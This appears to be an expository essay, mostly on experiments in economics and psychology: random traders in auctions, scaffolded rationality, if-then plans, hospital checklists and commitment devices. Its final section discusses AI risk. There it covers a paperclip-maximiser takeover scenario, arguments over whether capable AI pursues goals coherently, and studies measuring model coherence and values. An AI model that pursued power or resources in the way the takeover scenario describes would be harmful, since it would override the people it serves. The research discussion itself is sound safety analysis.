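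Twelve copies of this program achieved an efficiency of around 99%, virtually the same as the students. Efficiency is the total gain from trades as a share of the largest gain possible. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for mistakes in their software and found many, but none that changed the result. When they let the traders make losing trades, efficiency was low and prices swung wildly. Gode and Sunder (1993) concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

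Forbidding losses doesn't by itself ensure that traders achieve the largest possible total gain. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) shows this with an example. Five buyers value a good at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and five sellers have costs of $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The largest total gain, $15, comes from pairing the $10 buyer with the $1 seller, the $8 buyer with the $3 seller and the $6 buyer with the $5 seller. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on down the list, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only $5, or 33% of what was possible.

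The auction makes the better outcome more likely. A buyer who values the good at $10 bids a random amount up to $10, averaging $5, while a buyer who values it at $2 averages $1. Since only the highest bid counts, the first buyer usually trades sooner. Low-cost sellers have the same advantage, so the low-value buyers and high-cost sellers who should stay out of the market mostly don't trade.

### Whose rule was it?

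Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as discipline that the market imposes, like a budget. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no real market could impose it. Suppose a buyer comes to an auction with $100 and wants a lamp that is worth $40 to them. The auctioneer has reason to stop the buyer from bidding $120, but doesn't know what the lamp is worth to the buyer and has no reason to care if they bid $60, so only the buyer can prevent that mistake. Tubaro also concludes that Gode and Sunder's traders had more than zero intelligence, though much less than economists usually assume.

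This objection seems right, and it means the experiment tested the traders' judgment, not the auction. Traders with and without the ban used the same auction and differed only in a small part of their judgment, which turned out to be essential. A different study tested the auction rules. In the original design, traders could keep drawing new prices, so an unlucky bid did them little harm. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these extra chances and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. The double auction then does better than other ways of arranging trades one after another. So sensible rules make up for some lack of intelligence, but not all of it.

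The random traders resemble people less closely in their prices. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices within a trading period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for people. A program with a simple form of learning came close to the human figure, at 1.74. The random traders' prices tend to approach equilibrium late in a period, because the buyers and sellers with most to gain have already left, but they swing widely again when the next period begins.

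The random traders can also miss the right price on average. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that this happens when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other, and that the size of the error can be predicted from the probabilities alone. If 20 sellers each have one lamp that cost them $50, and 10 buyers would each pay up to $100, competition should push the price down to about $50 because there are more lamps than buyers. But random sellers don't undercut one another, so prices range from $50 to $100 and average well above $50. When Cliff and Bruten gave their traders a simple form of machine learning, prices became much more like those in human markets.

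None of this makes any trader coherent. A seller with a cost of $34 may ask for $150 and, a moment later, $40. The experiment shows that we can't infer that people are rational from the efficiency of their market, but it doesn't show that markets improve anyone's choices.

### Firms, voters and the strength of the scaffold

In the 1990s several philosophers and political scientists drew on such results to develop a general account of where rational-choice theory works. The theory explains behavior by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that its successes often have little to do with psychology. According to Protevi's (2016) *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they thought the theory "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

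Two bakers in a town with many bakeries may work for different reasons, one to make money and the other to impress a relative. If they have the same rent and flour bills to cover, they will end up charging much the same for bread, or one will close. An economist can predict the price from their costs and competition without knowing either baker's motive. Satz and Ferejohn made the same point about political parties, which compete for office and are easier to predict than individual voters, who lose almost nothing by choosing on a whim.

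Andy Clark built on their argument in *Economic Reason* (1996), a paper on the interplay of individual learning and external structure. He describes human reasoning as a series of quick responses, made under time pressure and closely adapted to outside circumstances. Where competition has shaped a firm's policies and customs, its staff become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine". Clark calls this highly scaffolded choice. He argues that consumers have weaker scaffolding and depend more on their own ideas, so the standard theory predicts their behavior less well.

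Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions*, doubt that contrast between firms and consumers. Consumers have budgets too, and a budget was the only scaffold in Becker's argument. Firms don't reliably maximize profits, and they use prices inventively, for instance to find out how a rival will react. The difference is probably one of degree, since losses can put a firm out of business but foolish purchases don't usually stop a consumer from shopping.

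The argument can also become circular. If the only sign of strong scaffolding is that people behave as the theory predicts, the account can't be shown to be wrong. Testing it requires cases in which someone deliberately strengthens or weakens the outside structure and observes what people do. Wilcox (2008), in *Against Simplicity and Cognitive Individualism*, complains that most laboratory experiments instead cut people off from the advisers, tools and records they would normally use, and then study how they behave without them.

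### What trading does to people

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu added one such structure, a money pump, in an experiment published in 1990. They ran it on people who made preference reversals, and the reversals had almost disappeared after about three rounds.

This is good evidence that a money pump can correct the inconsistency it exploits. It is weaker evidence that ordinary markets do the same, because few people meet a dealer who knows exactly which of their preferences conflict and exploits the conflict at once. Someone who overpays for a risky investment may not find out for years, and may then blame bad luck.

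Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren asked in 2003 whether the lesson carries over from one setting to another. Their participants made choices in two settings, but their reversals were exploited in only one. Reversals became less common in both, so the participants seem to have become more consistent themselves, at least within one session. They did this mostly by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet rather than by changing which bet they chose.

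John List looked for the effects of long experience among people who trade sports memorabilia. At a trade show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. Since the assignment was random, about half should have wanted to swap. In results published in 2003, about 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did. The visitors showed what economists call the endowment effect, a tendency to prefer a thing because one already has it. Someone whose preference between two objects depends on which one they were given has no stable ranking of them.

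In a later study, List found that experienced traders were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, goods they didn't deal in. This is one of the few signs that a market can make people more coherent across situations. Selection could explain the original comparison, because people who aren't attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. List addressed this in 2011 by giving randomly chosen people extra trading experience, and they too became more willing to swap.

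It is less clear what the traders had learned. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard reported in 2010 that people they had forced to trade in practice rounds no longer showed the endowment effect, while those who had been free to refuse still did. Perhaps inexperienced people know which object they like but are wary of trading.

### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

When bids in a repeated market settle down, traders may have discovered what the good is worth to them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden suggested in 2003 that traders may instead just be following the price, an effect they called shaping. For example, someone who bids $4 for a lottery ticket and sees that tickets sold for $7 might bid $6 in the next round. After several rounds of such adjustments, everyone's bids would lie close together and look stable.

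In one experiment, people bought and sold lotteries in repeated auctions. People usually demand more to give up a lottery than they would pay to get it, and this gap shrank with repetition, which fits the idea that markets remove anomalies. But people also tended to move their bids toward the last price they had seen, even though the rules gave them no reason to. Some of the new consistency therefore came from the price itself, and a different price would have led people to settle on different values.

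Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated this in the same year. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each one. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a fine wine above an ordinary one.

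Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". Each student's prices were consistent with one another, but a meaningless number had raised or lowered them all. In another of their experiments, people bid in groups for the job of listening to an unpleasant noise. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started from different numbers did not approach a common price. The size of such effects is in doubt, since Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak ones in similar experiments in 2012.

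If the effect is real, even at a modest size, coherence is weak evidence that a market has revealed what people want. A student could score a perfect 1 on the consistency index even if a government office set the prices.

### Rats, monkeys and Dutch adults

Animal experiments provide the strongest objection to the view that coherent choice depends on institutions. In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a fixed number of lever presses a day to spend on root beer and Collins mix, a sweet drink. They raised the price of one drink by giving less of it per press, and adjusted the number of presses so that the rat could still get its old mixture. The rats switched toward the other drink. Pigeons responded to prices in much the same way. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported that capuchin monkeys they had taught to trade tokens for food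 bought more of whatever became cheaper, and that the monkeys' choices largely fitted a stable ranking.

A defender of scaffolds can reply that the animals had one, because the experimenters supplied the budget, the prices and the tokens. Becker's random shoppers would also have bought less of a drink when its price rose, so the scaffold could explain the direction of the change. It doesn't explain why one animal's choices were consistent across many different budgets, because random choices often conflict. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as a rival explanation of demand.

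Animals aren't always consistent either. Thomas Waite found in 2001 that gray jays had circular preferences when getting more raisins meant going farther into a tube, much as the job candidate of 1955 did when higher pay meant lower rank. Still, the experiments with rats and monkeys make it hard to believe that consistent choices between two familiar foods require culture. They provide no evidence about whether culture is necessary for plans that last for months or promises to strangers.

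The best evidence on a whole human population comes from the 2014 study of Dutch adults by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues that linked consistency to household wealth. Its 1,182 participants each made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The prices varied, so an extra dollar in one account might cost two dollars in the other. The average consistency index was about 0.88, far above the score of simulated people who chose at random.

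Nobody competed with these adults or exploited their mistakes, so their consistency didn't come from market pressure during the test. It may have come partly from years of shopping and saving, but the study can't separate that experience from schooling or natural ability. The screen also helped by limiting them to points on the budget line, so they couldn't overspend. But everyone had the same screen, so it can't explain why younger, richer and better-educated people were more consistent.

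## Written plans, checklists and commitments tested in trials, 1987 to the present

The Dutch adults made all 25 choices in one sitting, so their scores can't show whether they would stick to a plan. Sticking to a plan requires coherence over time, and researchers have tested ways to help people do it in hundreds of trials.

### What a plan does

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people make plans because they have too little time and attention to work out afresh what to do at every moment. Suppose Maya decides on Monday to visit her father on Saturday by the 9 a.m. train. She can then stop comparing Saturday with Sunday. Her plan also rules out conflicting options, so when a friend suggests lunch on Saturday, she can decline without weighing the lunch against the visit. And it helps her coordinate her actions over the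 week, since she knows she has to buy a ticket and finish her work by Friday.

Bratman thought a plan must be fairly stable to do all this. If Maya reconsidered her decision every morning, she would lose most of the benefit of having made it. But she should reconsider it if her father catches the flu.

If Maya only keeps this plan in her head, she may forget it, remember it at 9:15, or talk herself out of it in bed. A note on the door would remind her, and with a nonrefundable ticket she would lose money by staying in bed. Researchers have tested both kinds of aid, as well as prompts that help people make a plan they then have to remember on their own.

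### If-then plans

*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) cites a review that found that only about half of the people who want to exercise do so. In 1993 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed implementation intentions as a remedy. These are plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", and he distinguished them from goal intentions, such as "I want to eat more fruit". Someone with that goal might plan, "If I look for a snack, I will eat an apple first."

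Gollwitzer thinks such a plan works in two steps. First, the person notices the situation in the "if" part more easily. Second, they link it so closely to the response that they begin to act without having to decide again. The instruction to make the plan is the outside support. After that, the person relies on memory, so this is a very quick form of internalization.

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students about projects they hoped to finish over a vacation. Those who had decided when and where to work on a difficult project finished it 62% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. The planners may have been more motivated, since the students had chosen whether to plan. In a second study, the researchers assigned the planning instead. Students had to write a report within two days of Christmas Eve, and about three-quarters of those told to choose a time and place for writing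 it finished on time, compared with a third of the rest.

A plan that runs automatically might be too rigid, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bieleke and colleagues describe three experiments in which students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible, but picking the card that appeared first brought a penalty. When the penalty was a burst of noise, students who had only a goal picked that card less and less, from 74% of the time to 60%, while students with an if-then plan hardly changed, going from 72% to 70%. When the penalty was losing money, the planners dropped from 72% to 31%. They kept to their plans when the penalty was small and often abandoned them when it was large, much as Bratman recommended. In *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, though, if-then plans helped people learn the right responses but made them do worse on a later test, whether or not the right response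 had changed.

### How large is the effect?

In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one, compared with 50% if plans had no effect.

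Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom have since combined 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the results:

| Estimate | *d* | Share of non-planners whom the average planner beats |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| Behavior only | 0.27 | 61% |
| All outcomes, first correction for publication bias | 0.35 | 64% |
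| All outcomes, second correction | 0.15 | 56% |

Publication bias makes the average published effect too large, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. The first correction, trim-and-fill, assumes that results should scatter evenly around the average and adds the studies that seem to be missing. The second averages over several models of how results get published. The two corrections disagree so much that the true average is hard to estimate, but it is very probably above zero and well below 0.65.

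The 2006 analysis had seemed to avoid this problem. Chou reports in *Implementation Intentions* that its published and unpublished studies had almost the same average effect, but this comparison covered only the unpublished studies that Gollwitzer and Sheeran could find. In a separate analysis, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average effect also depended heavily on which studies were included. It was 0.31 overall, 0.18 without a few small studies that had unusually large effects, and 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias.

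### Vaccinations, votes and gym visits

*Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) reports a field trial with 3,272 employees of an American utility company. All of them received a mailing with the times and places of free flu-shot clinics. Some mailings also had a space to write down a date, or a date and a time. Nobody collected the answers, so employees weren't making a promise to anyone.

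Without a prompt, 33.1% of employees got the shot. The prompt for a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points, or one more vaccination for every 24 mailings. The prompt for a date alone added 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The mailings were otherwise the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of a very small planning aid.

At clinics open for a single day, the fuller prompt had an effect of 7.9 to 9.5 points, depending on the method of analysis. The effect was smaller and uncertain at clinics open for several days. Milkman and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but it makes sense if the prompt works by preventing forgetfulness, since an employee who forgets a one-day clinic can't go on another day.

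David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested planning on a larger scale before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, with 287,228 registered Democrats. As The Behavioral Scientist reports, callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those who received no call. Many people never answered, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 points. It was 9.1 points for those who were the only eligible voter at home and not significant in households with more eligible voters, perhaps because people who live together already plan when to vote.

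Exercise is harder because people have to do it repeatedly. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked 877 gym members to fill in a timetable. Half marked the days and times they planned to work out over the next two weeks, and could receive the plans as calendar invitations. The other half marked when they had worked out in the previous two weeks. The planners then went to the gym 2.3 times on average, and the others 2.6 times. The data rule out an increase of more than about 2% at the usual level of confidence.

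The planners had taken the planning seriously. They were 21 percentage points more likely to go on a day they had marked than on one they hadn't. So the plans predicted when people went but didn't make them go more often. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people with a routine may only have written it down, or that a planned visit on Tuesday may have replaced an unplanned one on Wednesday.

A defender of if-then plans could reply that "gym, Tuesday, 6 p.m." isn't one. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) argue in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* that a calendar entry lacks a cue that a person will see or feel at the right moment, such as hunger in the office. They combined 12 comparisons that used strict if-then plans and found a small effect, with people reporting that they ate 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, or about 23 grams.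 But if calendar entries don't count as if-then plans, the successful flu-shot prompt isn't evidence for if-then plans either, because it was also a calendar entry.

Trials of written plans in cancer screening found a large effect at first and almost none later. In 2000, Sheeran and Sheina Orbell asked women at an English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Of these women, 92% attended, compared with 69% of a comparison group. But only 114 women took part, and nearly all were keen to attend. A recent review of breast screening, *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, found no significant effect from adding planning leaflets, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful one. The protocol for a Scottish trial of bowel screening, *Increasing uptake of FIT colorectal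 screening*, describes a planning tool on which people match obstacles to solutions. Katie Robb and colleagues published the results in 2025, covering about 40,000 people. The tool made no difference to how many people returned their test kits, but a suggested deadline helped slightly.

Effects should shrink somewhat when a trial reaches people who care less. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analyzed 123 trials of nudges, light prompts of this sort, with over 20 million participants. They trace part of the variation in results to how motivated people already were, and part to whether the new action replaced one that people would have taken anyway. Milkman and colleagues had measured such replacement among employees on one insurance plan. About half a point of a six-point rise at the company's clinics came from people who would otherwise have got the shot elsewhere.

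### Checklists in hospitals

A checklist is still in front of people when they need it. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team had checklists for some emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with checklists and 23% without. This is strong evidence that checklists help while people have them at hand, because the same teams worked both with and without them.

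Results from real patients are harder to interpret. In 2006 Peter Pronovost, an American intensive-care doctor, and colleagues published a study of infections from catheters (tubes that doctors insert into large veins). Their checklist had five steps that every doctor already knew, including washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic. In 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

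Along with the checklist, hospitals put all the supplies on one cart, told each unit its infection rate and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step. The study also had no comparison group. When England copied the program, infections fell there too, but Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections had also been falling in units that hadn't joined yet. Some of Michigan's improvement may therefore have come from a general trend.

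The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In one item, everyone gives their name and role. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published the results of testing the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published results from 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, which had adopted surgical checklists under pressure from the province. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order.

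| Study | Complications, without and with | Deaths, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 11.0%, 7.0% | 1.5%, 0.8% |
| Ontario (2014) | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Norway (2015) | 19.9%, 11.5% | 1.6%, 1.0% |

The studies counted complications differently, so the figures are comparable only within each row. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only in the first study. Ontario's data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't rule out that the checklist saved lives. Ontario's complication rate barely changed, which is more discouraging.

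Study design explains part of the difference. The study of eight hospitals compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so other improvements, or staff taking more care because researchers were watching, could have inflated the effect. Deaths fell by almost half, although the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose only from 34% to 57%. The Norwegian trial is better evidence because it introduced the checklist in random order, which helps separate its effect from general trends, and it still found a large fall in complications.

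Poor compliance is probably another part of the explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but a tick doesn't prove that anyone did the check. In 2012 Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed perfect compliance. On average, the teams carried out about four of the 13 checks they were supposed to make before the first cut. This is the kind of gap between formal procedures and actual work that Meyer and Rowan described.

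Teamwork may also matter. Julia Neily and colleagues found in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18% in American veterans' hospitals that had trained their staff to speak up and hold briefings with checklists, and by 7% in hospitals still waiting for the training. The hospitals weren't chosen at random. But if this explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from changing who may speak to whom, which a province can't do just by sending hospitals a form.

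### Locking up the money

Unlike a plan or a checklist, a commitment device can stop someone who changes their mind, because it makes a later choice expensive or impossible, as the baker's contract did. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank clients in the Philippines an account that locked up their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, and only 28% of the clients accepted. Even so, savings grew by 81 percentage points more over a year among everyone assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined, than in a comparison group.

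Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher commitment with Filipino smokers, in a trial published in 2010. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the whole deposit went to charity. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the deal were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't. If the entire effect came from the 11%, signing up raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

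The low take-up limits how much such devices can do for a population. Some people may decline because they don't expect to give in, and others because they expect to give in and lose the money. Both trials compared everyone offered an account with everyone not offered one, so the volunteers' motivation can't explain the results.

### After the support ends

Giné and colleagues gave the smokers a surprise test six months after the deposits had ended, and the difference was still there. Nobody was risking money by then, so the deposits seem to have helped some people change for good. The savings account had a less lasting effect, and after two and a half years the difference in savings was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Carrera and colleagues note that the effects of paying people to exercise often fade too.

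In a trial in northern India, a childbirth checklist had less effect after the coaches who encouraged its use left. Katherine Semrau and colleagues introduced the checklist in 60 health centers, sent coaches to visit for eight months, and compared these centers with 60 others. Two months in, birth attendants carried out 73% of the essential practices in the centers with the checklist and 42% in the others. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%, so the advantage had shrunk by about 40%. Deaths and serious complications among mothers and babies were equally common in both groups. Lasting effects hardly matter for most planning prompts, because they target occasional acts such as getting a yearly flu shot.

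These tools seem to help mainly people who already want the result. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer found in 2005 that planning when and where to study helped students who strongly intended to study, but not those who didn't. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment with nearly 3 million people in which a reminder to schedule a flu shot raised vaccination by about 1 percentage point among people who had been vaccinated the year before. The researchers regarded these people as already convinced and needing help only to act. Commitment accounts for quitting smoking also attract people who already want to quit, since someone happy to smoke has no reason to risk a deposit. The flu-shot trial at the utility company is slightly less clear, because Milkman and colleagues recorded who got the shot but not who had intended to. A few employees may have decided to get one only when they saw the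 blank space for the date.

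## The argument reaches AI risk, 2021 to 2026

A smoker who wants to quit may need to put down a deposit, which they lose if they smoke, to stick to the decision. Some researchers fear that advanced AI will need no such help to act coherently. They expect AI to pursue one goal more consistently as it becomes more capable, and they consider that coherence dangerous.

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who doubts the argument, summarizes it roughly like this:

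1. People will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, and later far more intelligent ones.
2. These machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal people program or train them to pursue.
3. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, the result will be a disaster, because power and resources help with almost any goal.

In the standard example, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories. This scenario assumes that the AI acts coherently over time. An AI that kept undoing its own actions, for example by seizing a steel mill and then giving it back, would be much less of a threat.

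### Does incoherence correct itself?

One reason to expect coherence is that incoherence wastes resources, as the money pump shows. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave.

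Grace thinks such waste creates pressure toward coherence. The program might detect the problem and revise its own preferences. Its makers might correct it themselves or use a training method that corrects it by rewarding success. A less wasteful program might also drive it out of the market, much as unprofitable firms disappear in Alchian's account.

The main objection, which Grace attributes to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that any behavior is coherent given the right goal. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted a few days in Paris. Even a creature twitching on the floor could be coherent, if its goal is to make that exact series of twitches. Coherence theorems therefore can't show that an AI will pursue anything that looks like a goal, let alone a dangerous one.

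Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. Coherence depends on whether an agent's motives actually conflict, not on whether an observer can invent a goal that fits its behavior. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

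Grace also expects an agent that resolves its conflicting preferences to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it used to accept anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire. It would then waste less and pursue its old aims more effectively.

This answers the logical objection but leaves open how strong the pressure is, as Grace acknowledges. People are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. They quickly correct their choices when they face money pumps in the laboratory, but there is little evidence that they face them elsewhere. The pressure on AI should be greatest where mistakes cost somebody money, as with the gym membership. There may be no pressure on a system that has nothing like preferences.

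### Experts rank crows, companies and computer programs

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tested the assumption that smarter things are more coherent by surveying 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence judges considered how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. None of the judges knew the hypothesis.

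Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence. A crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its aims. The question also mixed simplicity with self-consistency. A person's goals are less simple than a thermostat's, but a job, two children and a place in a choir need not undermine one another. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts use the word "coherent" than of how future machines will behave.

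Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that organizations may be more coherent than individuals, because their rules for making decisions direct many people toward one goal. If so, developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful. Weber's account of bureaucracy fits this suggestion, but List and Pettit's example of three judges shows that a group can be less consistent than its members. Whether a group is more or less consistent than its members depends on its rules, and the survey didn't compare different rules.

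Even a less coherent AI could be more dangerous if it were capable enough. Sohl-Dickstein proposes a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose one AI has a total capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 60. A second AI has a total capability of 300 but applies only 40% of it coherently, so its effective capability is 120. If notes and checks raised the second AI's coherent fraction to 60%, its effective capability would rise to 180 without any change to the model.

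### How errors vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured coherence directly instead of asking for opinions. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 100, and each of three models gives two answers equally often:

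| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 98 and 114 | 106 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 90 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All three models have the same total error. But the model that always answers 110 makes the same mistake every time, as an AI with the wrong goal might, while the errors of the model that answers 90 or 110 cancel out on average.

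The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. All were current in mid-2025 but are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

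The most consistent finding was that error incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but Hägele and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they could reach it reliably.

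Averaging several attempts, a simple scaffold outside the model, made errors more consistent. For the model that answers 98 or 114, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 64 to 16 and leave bias² at 36. The error would fall from 100 to 52 and error incoherence from 0.64 to 0.31, so most of the remaining error would be a consistent mistake. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in the same way with groups of up to 32 attempts. However, an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

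Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry that an AI could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

Critics replied that error incoherence has little to do with how dangerous a model is. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that variance can make up nearly all of a model's error even when that error is tiny. If the right answer is 100, a model that answers 99 or 101 is off by only 1, yet it gets the highest possible error incoherence score, which is 1. Such a model could carry out a harmful plan far more reliably than any model in the table. A broken model that always gave the same wrong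 answer would count as perfectly coherent. In response, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only whether errors were consistent between attempts.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whatever the model.

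Error incoherence provides information that total error doesn't, because it shows whether a model's mistakes are likely to push in one direction. But Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known target to calculate bias, so their results can't show how consistently a model would pursue a hidden goal of its own.

### Do models act on their preferences?

Other researchers look for signs of goals in the choices that models make. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as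 models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences hold up when the options change slightly. For example, a model that would rather save ten species than build a library should also choose saving twenty species over the library. They used 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each better than the one below it, and compared every outcome with 30 others from outside the ladder. As the outcomes on a ladder improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative.

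On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed. Yet the models could usually recognize which of two outcomes from the same ladder was better, picking it 97.3% of the time. The low pass rate partly reflects a strict test, because one small dip at any of a ladder's six steps is enough to fail. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of comparisons would pass.

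Reasoning improved results more than size did. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, passed 25.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.2% with it, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% without reasoning. In economic choices, by contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models almost always obeyed the rule that more is better. The ladders included topics such as religion and personal freedom, where the models did worst, perhaps because people disagree about these topics in the text the models learned from.

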